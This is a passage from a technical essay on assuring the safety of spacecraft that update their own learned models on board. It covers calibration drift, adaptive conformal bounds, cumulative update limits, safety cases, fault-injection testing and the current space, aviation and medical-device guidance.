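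The short memory also helps when a spacecraft is coasting. Models that differ only in thrust then make identical predictions, so the software keeps them all. The craft returns to worst-case caution within one short period, whereas the drift-widened range would take five hours to fall from 70 to 60 per cent. The short memory discards useful information about the thruster, but it does not require assuming that the thruster weakens slowly.

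### Calibration after conditions change

A threshold calibrated on past data loses its guarantee when new cases come from different conditions. Suppose a monitor gives a controller 80 seconds to recover from a fault because 95 per cent of recorded recoveries took less time than that. In the same records, 80 per cent took less than 64 seconds. If a sluggish actuator makes every recovery take 25 per cent longer, those that used to take 64 seconds will take 80. The monitor will then interrupt 20 per cent of the recoveries that would have succeeded, instead of 5 per cent. Calibrating on 10,000 old recoveries instead of 99 would not help, because they would only describe the old conditions more precisely.

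Zheng and colleagues note that such a change may not make the system unsafe immediately, but it can invalidate the calibration behind a run-time threshold. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how much new data a guarantee might need. Their models predict a range of behaviour wide enough to include every recorded test. If a new test comes from the same conditions, the expected probability that its results stay within the range is at least

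$$1 - \frac{p}{n+1},$$

where $p$ is the number of values fitted to the data and $n$ the number of tests. With six fitted values, a 95 per cent guarantee takes 119 tests. At one test manoeuvre per hour, a damaged spacecraft would need five days.

Until enough new measurements arrive, Lützow and colleagues widen the range by a margin based on engineering judgement, and they state that this has no statistical guarantee. Once new data are available, a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the old range is kept. A setting of 1 keeps all of it, and 0 starts again from the new data alone.

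Adaptive conformal methods do not assume that conditions stay the same, but they promise less. After each prediction, the software adjusts the error rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to set the next range:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ a small step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next range. Once $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, the range includes every possible outcome and the software cannot miss again, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. Adding up the changes over $T$ predictions gives

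$$\text{misses} \le \alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 + \gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With the target and starting value both at 5 per cent and $\gamma = 0.01$, at most 11 of the first 100 predictions and 56 of the first 1,000 can miss, however the conditions change.

This limit applies to the average, so misses can still cluster. After 90 correct predictions, the same settings allow ten misses in a row, possibly during the final approach. The method also requires checking whether each prediction was right. The craft can check a predicted change in speed by measuring it seconds later, but it cannot check the recovery deadline this way, because once the fallback has taken over, there is no way to observe whether the original controller would have recovered.

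Adaptive ranges can also hide a growing fault. As a thruster gets worse, the software widens its predicted ranges and keeps the miss rate near 5 per cent, so a monitor that counts misses may raise no alarm. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. The craft should therefore also monitor the width of the range and switch to the fallback when the range is wider than the safety proof allows.

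### Small updates that add up

A series of small updates can add up to a large, unsafe change even if each one passes its test. Suppose the craft is allowed to raise its thrust estimate by up to 1 percentage point at a time, because this shortens the braking distance by at most 17 centimetres. A slightly biased sensor could cause 20 such updates, raising the estimate from 60 to 80 per cent. If the true thrust is still 60 per cent, the craft will then hit the obstacle at 0.25 metres per second.

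The test failed to catch this because it compared each candidate only with the previous version. The craft should also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the last version that engineers approved. In the earlier last-layer example, the old proof allowed a total weight change of 0.1. Ten updates of 0.02 in the same direction would each fall within that limit but add up to 0.2, so the craft must measure the change from the network used in the proof. A certified box of weights avoids the problem because its limits stay fixed however many updates the craft makes.

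Performance can decline in the same way. If each update is allowed to raise the error rate by 1 percentage point, ten updates can raise it from 5 to 15 per cent.

The chance of accepting a bad update by luck also grows with each update. Dividing the permitted risk equally, as in the earlier example with ten candidates, works only if engineers know how many updates the mission will need. Otherwise, they can set a total risk of 5 per cent and give each update half of what remains, so the first gets 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25, and so on. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the first update needs about 3,700 trials without a failure and the tenth about 9,900. Eventually the craft cannot collect enough evidence for another update and has to wait for engineers on Earth.

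Updates to different parts of the craft can also be combined. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each part's model covers that part's behaviour, the connected models cover the whole system's behaviour. In the statistical version, the risks that the models miss some behaviour add up. With 119 tests and six fitted values per part, a 95 per cent guarantee for each of three parts becomes an 85 per cent guarantee for the whole system.

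Zheng and colleagues suggest rechecking only the evidence that an update affects. This requires a record of what each proof assumes. If the braking proof allows distance errors of up to 0.5 metres, a new camera network that stays within that limit does not affect it. A network with a smaller average error but occasional errors of 0.8 metres would invalidate the proof.

### Faults outside every stored model

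Even if engineers store a range of thrust values, a fault can still occur that none of them explains, such as a thruster firing two seconds late. Once the craft detects that its models have failed, it can only retreat.

Ranking the models cannot show that they all fit badly, because one will always fit best, so the craft also needs a fixed limit on the best model's error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that accurate flying does not prove the model is right. A hovering craft with a thruster at 60 per cent effectiveness may hold its position within centimetres, because its controller keeps increasing the commanded thrust until the craft stops drifting. The unusually large commands are a better sign of the fault than the position error.

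An alarm is useful only if the craft can still act on it. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore asks designers to report the states from which the backup can stop, how much control it needs, the longest delay it can tolerate and the sensors it relies on. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds that restrictions must take effect while recovery is still possible.

The retreat should not depend on the craft learning the new fault, since even Shojaei's adaptive controller recovered from at most two-thirds of faults outside its training range. Near an asteroid, the most reliable retreat is to be already on a path that misses the surface with every thruster off. Where the craft has to approach more directly, flying slowly greatly shortens the distance it needs to stop. With only 10 per cent thrust, it needs 62.5 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second but 10 metres from 0.2 metres per second, though the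 slower approach takes two and a half times as long.

### Landing and other phases without a retreat

During a landing, the craft may be unable to stop, climb away or wait. Gravity also makes a loss of thrust much more serious. Suppose a Mars lander descends at 30 metres per second, and its healthy engines can accelerate it at 6 metres per second squared. Gravity cancels 3.7 of that, leaving 2.3 for braking. The figures below are illustrative and ignore the fuel the lander burns.

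| Engine thrust | Braking left after gravity | Distance to stop from 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 m/s² | 196 m |
| 90% | 1.7 m/s² | 265 m |
| 80% | 1.1 m/s² | 409 m |
| 60% | None | Cannot stop |

A 20 per cent loss of thrust more than doubles the stopping distance, whereas in the asteroid example it adds only 25 per cent.

The rule that updates may only tighten the limits also works less well here. Approval from Earth cannot arrive during a seven-minute descent, and extra caution can be unsafe. If the lander underestimates its thrust, it brakes early, spends longer working against gravity and may run out of fuel. Both bounds on the thrust must therefore be accurate before the descent begins.

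The lander should learn while it can still stay in orbit. It can fire its engines there to narrow the range of possible thrust values, then start the descent only if a stored controller can land safely across that whole range. A drift of 2 percentage points per hour adds less than a quarter of a point during a seven-minute descent, so the main remaining danger is a sudden fault.

To prepare for sudden faults, engineers can verify several controllers before launch, each for a different range of thrust, and let the lander switch between them. Borquez and colleagues applied their precomputed regions to a similar problem, landing a rocket on a platform that drifts at sea, where the changing parameter is the platform's position. Switching takes far less time than retraining, but the lander still has to identify the fault correctly.

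If no stored controller can land safely, the guarantee no longer holds. Like Borquez and colleagues' vehicle after its engine failed, the lander should then do whatever gives it the best chance of surviving. Engineers can store a rule in advance, such as choosing the controller with the lowest impact speed under the worst model that still fits the data.

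## Judging the evidence before flight

A reviewer of ordinary flight software can examine the exact version that will fly. But when a spacecraft updates its own models, most of the versions it will use don't exist before launch, so the reviewer has to judge the process that will produce them.

### What the reviewer approves

Engineers can fix six parts of the process before launch. The examples below are for a craft that approaches an obstacle and updates its estimate of its thruster's strength.

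| Part of the process | Example |
|---|---|
| Admissible set | Thrust between 60 and 100 per cent |
| Data checks | At least 100 braking readings that agree with a second sensor; discard any above 0.03 m/s² |
| Acceptance test | The new value predicts a separate set of firings at least as well as the old one |
| Fallback | Assumes 60 per cent thrust for braking and 100 per cent for speeding up, whatever the estimate |
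| Frequency and size of changes | Increases at most once a day, and never more than 5 percentage points above the last value engineers approved; decreases at any time |
| Records sent to Earth | Old and new values, the readings behind them, and every test result, including rejections |

The size limit applies only to increases in the estimate. If it applied to decreases too, a craft whose thruster suddenly fell from 100 to 60 per cent would have to keep its estimate at 95 or above until engineers replied. A wrong decrease may waste time, but the fallback ignores the estimate and can still stop the craft.

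The reviewer also needs to know how reliably the acceptance test rejects unsafe updates, and simulations can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose engineers simulate 3,000 faults, the craft computes an update after each one, and the test never accepts an unsafe update. If only ten of those updates were unsafe, the test could still accept up to about a quarter of all unsafe updates, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers should therefore run the test on deliberately unsafe updates. If it rejects 300 out of 300, that limit falls to 1 per cent, though only for the kinds of unsafe update the engineers thought of.

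The records should include rejected candidates, because a candidate that passed after 39 others failed may have passed by luck. For a single thrust value, the whole record fits in about a kilobyte, which takes 8 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second.

### A safety argument for the stopping craft

Engineers often present the evidence to a reviewer as a safety case, a written argument that links each claim to its evidence. A safety case is more useful if it also states what observation would prove each claim false.

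The main claim is that, after any update, the craft will not touch the obstacle if it starts its approach at least 25 metres away. Protected software holds the measured speed to 0.5 metres per second and starts full braking at a measured distance of 12.81 metres.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The thruster delivers at least 60 per cent of its rated force | Ground firings, including firings of worn thrusters | A 10-second test firing slows the craft by less than 0.08 m/s |
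| Distance readings are within 0.5 m and speed readings within 0.02 m/s | Calibration, and comparison of a camera with a laser | The camera and laser distances differ by more than 1 m |
| The craft brakes if 2 seconds pass without a valid safety check | Timing tests on the flight computer during training | A longer gap without braking |
| Braking from 12.81 m is early enough | The stopping formula, which a second team has checked | A test in which the other claims hold and the craft still hits the obstacle |
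| No update can change the protected software, its limits or the sensor calibration | Code inspection and tests of memory protection | A test update changes a protected byte |

The distance of 12.81 metres allows for the worst case in each of the first three rows. The true speed could be 0.52 metres per second, and stopping from that speed with the weakest thruster takes 11.27 metres. The distance error adds 0.5 metres, and two seconds of travel add 1.04.

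A reviewer can accept the argument before the updates exist because none of its claims depends on how good the updated controller is.

The first claim, that thrust can't fall below 60 per cent, is the weakest because the test firing could fail to show that it's false. At 50 per cent thrust, a 10-second firing slows the craft by 0.10 metres per second. Each speed reading can be wrong by 0.02, so the measured change could be anything from 0.06 to 0.14. It may therefore not fall below 0.08, the lowest measurement possible at 60 per cent thrust. To be sure of telling 50 per cent from 60, the craft would have to fire for just over 40 seconds, which would remove most of its speed. If the test misses the fault and every other error is at its limit, the craft hits the obstacle at 0.21 metres per second. The reviewer should therefore look hardest at the ground evidence for this claim, including what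 happens if a valve sticks.

### From simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in spacecraft autonomy, where people don't trust systems that have had little testing and are reluctant to give test opportunities to systems they don't trust. Their framework tries to close the gap in stages, each replacing part of the simulation with something real.

They applied it to a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

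| Stage | What is real | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the autonomy software | Thousands |
| Detailed simulation | Only the autonomy software | Runs with a model of the satellite |
| Processor in the loop | The spacecraft computer | Ten |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer, the attitude control board and reaction wheels | Eight |
| Surrogate vehicles | Physical motion, and sometimes sensors | None, mainly because the network did not interpret sensor data |
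| Orbit | Everything | A flight on the satellite |

In the processor-in-the-loop tests, the network ran on the spacecraft computer, connected to a simulator. These ten tests revealed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the software miscalculated the pointing commands. More runs of the simple simulation might never have exposed the first problem.

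In orbit, the satellite turned its sensor away as the Sun approached, as intended. Its orientation was typically within 5 degrees of the ground results, with larger differences just after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparison is good evidence that the simulators were accurate, but the team did not predict this flight in advance and considers such a prediction nearly impossible.

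They also tested a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model that predicts a network's performance from the activity of its inner layers. The satellite stopped meeting the 30-degree requirement after about 1,250 seconds because it was avoiding the Sun. BetterNet's predicted performance started to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. That much warning would be very useful, but the Sun's slow approach is much easier to anticipate than a sudden fault. Engineers also fit BetterNet to one particular network. If the spacecraft retrains that network, the same inner activity may no longer predict the same performance, so the watchdog needs checking too.

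Dunlap and colleagues' drone tests show what surrogate vehicles can add. In six experiments, the controller and safety filter used simulated positions while a drone followed the resulting path. In three repeat experiments, the controller and filter used the drone's measured position instead.

The researchers tested the filter with a controller that steered straight at the other spacecraft. With simulated positions, the filter kept the simulated craft the required 10 metres away, though the drone following it strayed inside the limit. With measured positions, both crossed the limit before the craft settled near it. One metre in space corresponded to 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory, so small errors in the drone's flight became large ones at full scale. The filter had no margin for these errors, and the researchers suggest using a type that has one.

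Measured positions also caused problems when a neural network was tested without the filter. Noise in the measurements made the network's thrust commands erratic, and the drone drifted towards a wall until a separate laboratory safety system intervened. A reviewer who had seen only the simulations would have been too confident in both the filter and the network.

Neither team trained a network during its tests. To test an update process, engineers would have to include a complete update at each stage of testing. With a drone, they could reduce its thrust to 60 per cent without giving its software the new value, let it compute and evaluate an update, and then see how it flies.

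Hobbs and colleagues expect on-board training to come last, after a period in which engineers retrain networks on the ground and upload new versions. Because on-board training leaves less time for testing, they expect safety to depend heavily on watchdogs and runtime assurance. They state that "verification of continuous learning on orbit is beyond the scope of this work".

### Injecting faults

Hobbs and colleagues point out that hardware-in-the-loop tests can include faulty sensors and actuators, but have not yet included them in their own. Tests with these faults are essential for a spacecraft that updates its own models, because it will often update them just after something has broken. Engineers should write down the correct response before each test, so that nobody can reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

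For the thruster, the tests should include strengths inside the admissible set, such as 60 and 75 per cent, and faults outside it, such as 50 per cent thrust or a two-second firing delay. The craft should update its model and finish its task when the thruster's behaviour is inside the set, and reject every update and retreat when it is outside. Some tests should introduce a second fault while the craft is still learning about the first.

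**Corrupted training data.** Suppose the thrust is 60 per cent, so that full braking slows the craft by 0.012 metres per second squared, and an error turns one of 100 readings into 0.5. The average rises to 0.0169, which implies 84 per cent thrust. The data check catches this error because it discards readings above 0.03. It will not catch a sensor that always reads 10 per cent too high and so raises the estimate to 66 per cent. Only the comparison with a second sensor can reveal that error, so the tests need to include small, steady errors as well as absurd values.

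Radiation can flip a bit in a stored number. If 0.6 is stored in the usual 32 bits, flipping one particular bit turns it into 0.85. A range check would accept this, because 85 per cent thrust is in the admissible set. A craft that relied on the value would start braking 7.35 metres from the obstacle instead of 10.42 and hit it at 0.27 metres per second.

A checksum detects a bit flip that happens in storage. If the flip happens during training, the craft may calculate the checksum from the damaged value, and the checksum will then match. Engineers should therefore test bit flips in storage, during training, and between the acceptance test and first use. For a final layer with 129 weights, like the one in the ION SCV004 cloud detector, they can test all 4,128 single-bit errors. A network with 1.55 million weights has about 50 million possible single-bit errors, so they would have to test a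 sample.

Training can take computing time away from the safety monitor and make it miss its deadline. Engineers should run the heaviest training job and then delay the monitor until the two-second limit in the safety argument has passed. They should also freeze the whole processor, because if the timer that triggers braking runs on it, the timer will freeze too and the craft will keep coasting.

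Power failures need similar tests, since training drew enough current to shut down the computer in Lupu and colleagues' ground test. If the power fails while the craft is saving an update, the memory may contain a mix of old and new weights that has never passed a test. After restarting, the craft must load a complete approved version.

### What current guidance covers

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for European space projects. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) leaves training on board "outside the scope of this document" on the grounds that such training is unlikely in the near future, although it had already been tried in orbit on OPS-SAT and ION SCV004.

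The handbook suggests that a spacecraft training a model on board could check the health of its own data or regularly send samples to Earth for review. Sending samples would help engineers find a biased sensor between updates, but it can't protect a spacecraft that must use an update before they reply.

The handbook also excludes category A software, the most critical kind, on which lives may depend. It contains advice rather than requirements. ECSS noted that no space agency had yet finished its standards for qualifying AI, and that "it is up to each project to define its own standards".

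As a rule of thumb, the handbook treats an F1 score above 0.9 as very good and advises discarding anything below 0.8. In the SpIRIT experiment, however, a rule that labelled every image "cloudy" would have scored 0.919, so a project should choose its tests carefully.

Under NASA's general software requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), safety-critical flight software must, among other things, detect unintended changes to its memory and recover to a known safe state, and respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard. An updated model would have to meet these requirements, but they do not provide a method for approving one.

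Aviation guidance doesn't apply to spacecraft, but it is more detailed and gives an idea of what regulators will accept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers models "'frozen' at the time of approval, but not online learning processes". It also excludes reinforcement learning and systems that act without human supervision, as a distant spacecraft would. For supervised learning, EASA said it would initially accept only applications below the two highest levels of criticality.

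In June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 for comment. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules, and advanced automation in which the human user may not be present. The announcement does not list online learning among the additions. A system can act without supervision using a model that never changes, so allowing more autonomy does not necessarily mean allowing the system to keep learning.

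EASA is also working on formal rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act.

For a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) drew up questions that regulators can ask about an AI system. One is how the operator will detect and manage worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. A spacecraft reviewer could ask the same question, and also ask how much the craft must be able to do before anyone on Earth sees the problem.

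SAE and EUROCAE, which set technical standards for aviation, are jointly writing a standard for developing and certifying machine learning. ECSS's handbook gives 2023 as the planned publication date, but EASA's Issue 02 still described the standard as under development in March 2024. The working group planned to begin with models trained before approval, so even a finished first edition would not solve most of the problem of on-board updates.

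### Approving a plan or approving every version

US medical-device law offers a precedent for approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, it has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan normally needs one. A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically.

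This closely matches the six-part process for a spacecraft. The description of changes corresponds to the admissible set, and the testing method includes the data checks and acceptance test. The comparison is weaker once the device is in use, because doctors may notice that a new version behaves strangely and the manufacturer can withdraw it. A lone spacecraft has to detect the problem itself and use its fallback until Earth can respond.

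If people review and approve every new version, they can spot things that no automatic test was designed to find. An engineer might, for example, question why SpIRIT's network became better at recognising clouds after training only on clear images. But a thorough review may delay each update by days, on top of the signal delay.

A pre-agreed plan removes the wait, but one mistake in the acceptance test can then affect every later update. The reviewer should therefore set the approval to expire. For example, after ten updates or 90 days, the craft could stop accepting new versions until engineers have checked its records.

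A spacecraft can use both methods. If the thruster weakens from 80 to 70 per cent, the craft can update its estimate immediately, because the plan covers that change. If the thruster starts firing two seconds late, the model needs a new term that the plan doesn't include. The craft can still compute the change, but it should send the result to Earth and wait on a safe path.

### The case for flying fixed models

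The simplest way to avoid approving unknown versions of a model is to fix the model before launch. All testing then applies to the software that will fly, and faulty sensor data cannot introduce errors into the model. The Hitomi failure began with an on-board update to a single quantity, the gyroscope bias. InnoCube's network and the one that Hobbs and colleagues flew both worked in orbit without learning there.

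A cautious fixed model can also add little time to a manoeuvre. Suppose the craft in the stopping example always assumes 60 per cent thrust and brakes gently from 10.42 metres, even though its thruster is healthy. It stops about 8 seconds later than a craft that coasts to 6.25 metres and brakes fully. Few missions would accept the risks of on-board learning to save 8 seconds. If the fixed model had to allow for 10 per cent thrust, the approach would still take less than two minutes longer.

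Engineers can also store several fixed models and let the spacecraft choose between them. This is still an on-board update, but it is the easiest kind to approve because every version exists before launch. ECSS similarly advises starting with the simplest model that could meet the need and considering solutions without machine learning.

Being unable to model a mission in advance is not always a good reason to let the spacecraft update its own models. When NASA's OSIRIS-REx reached the asteroid Bennu in 2018, it surveyed the surface for nearly two years before collecting a sample. This gave engineers on Earth time to build and check new models from the survey data. If a spacecraft can orbit safely and communicate with Earth, engineers should usually update its models this way.

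The argument for on-board learning is much stronger when the spacecraft can get the information it needs only at the last moment. It may not know the mass of a piece of debris until after grabbing it, when the combined object may already be tumbling. A flyby may be over before an answer can arrive from Earth. A fixed level of caution can also make the task impossible. In John Sabu's docking simulation, the cautious controller could dock only with the help of learning.

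A reviewer can therefore ask the project to show that its best fixed model fails, and then allow the spacecraft to learn only what cannot be known beforehand. For the captured debris, the spacecraft might update the mass, moment of inertia and centre of mass within limits set before launch, while keeping its thruster and camera models fixed.
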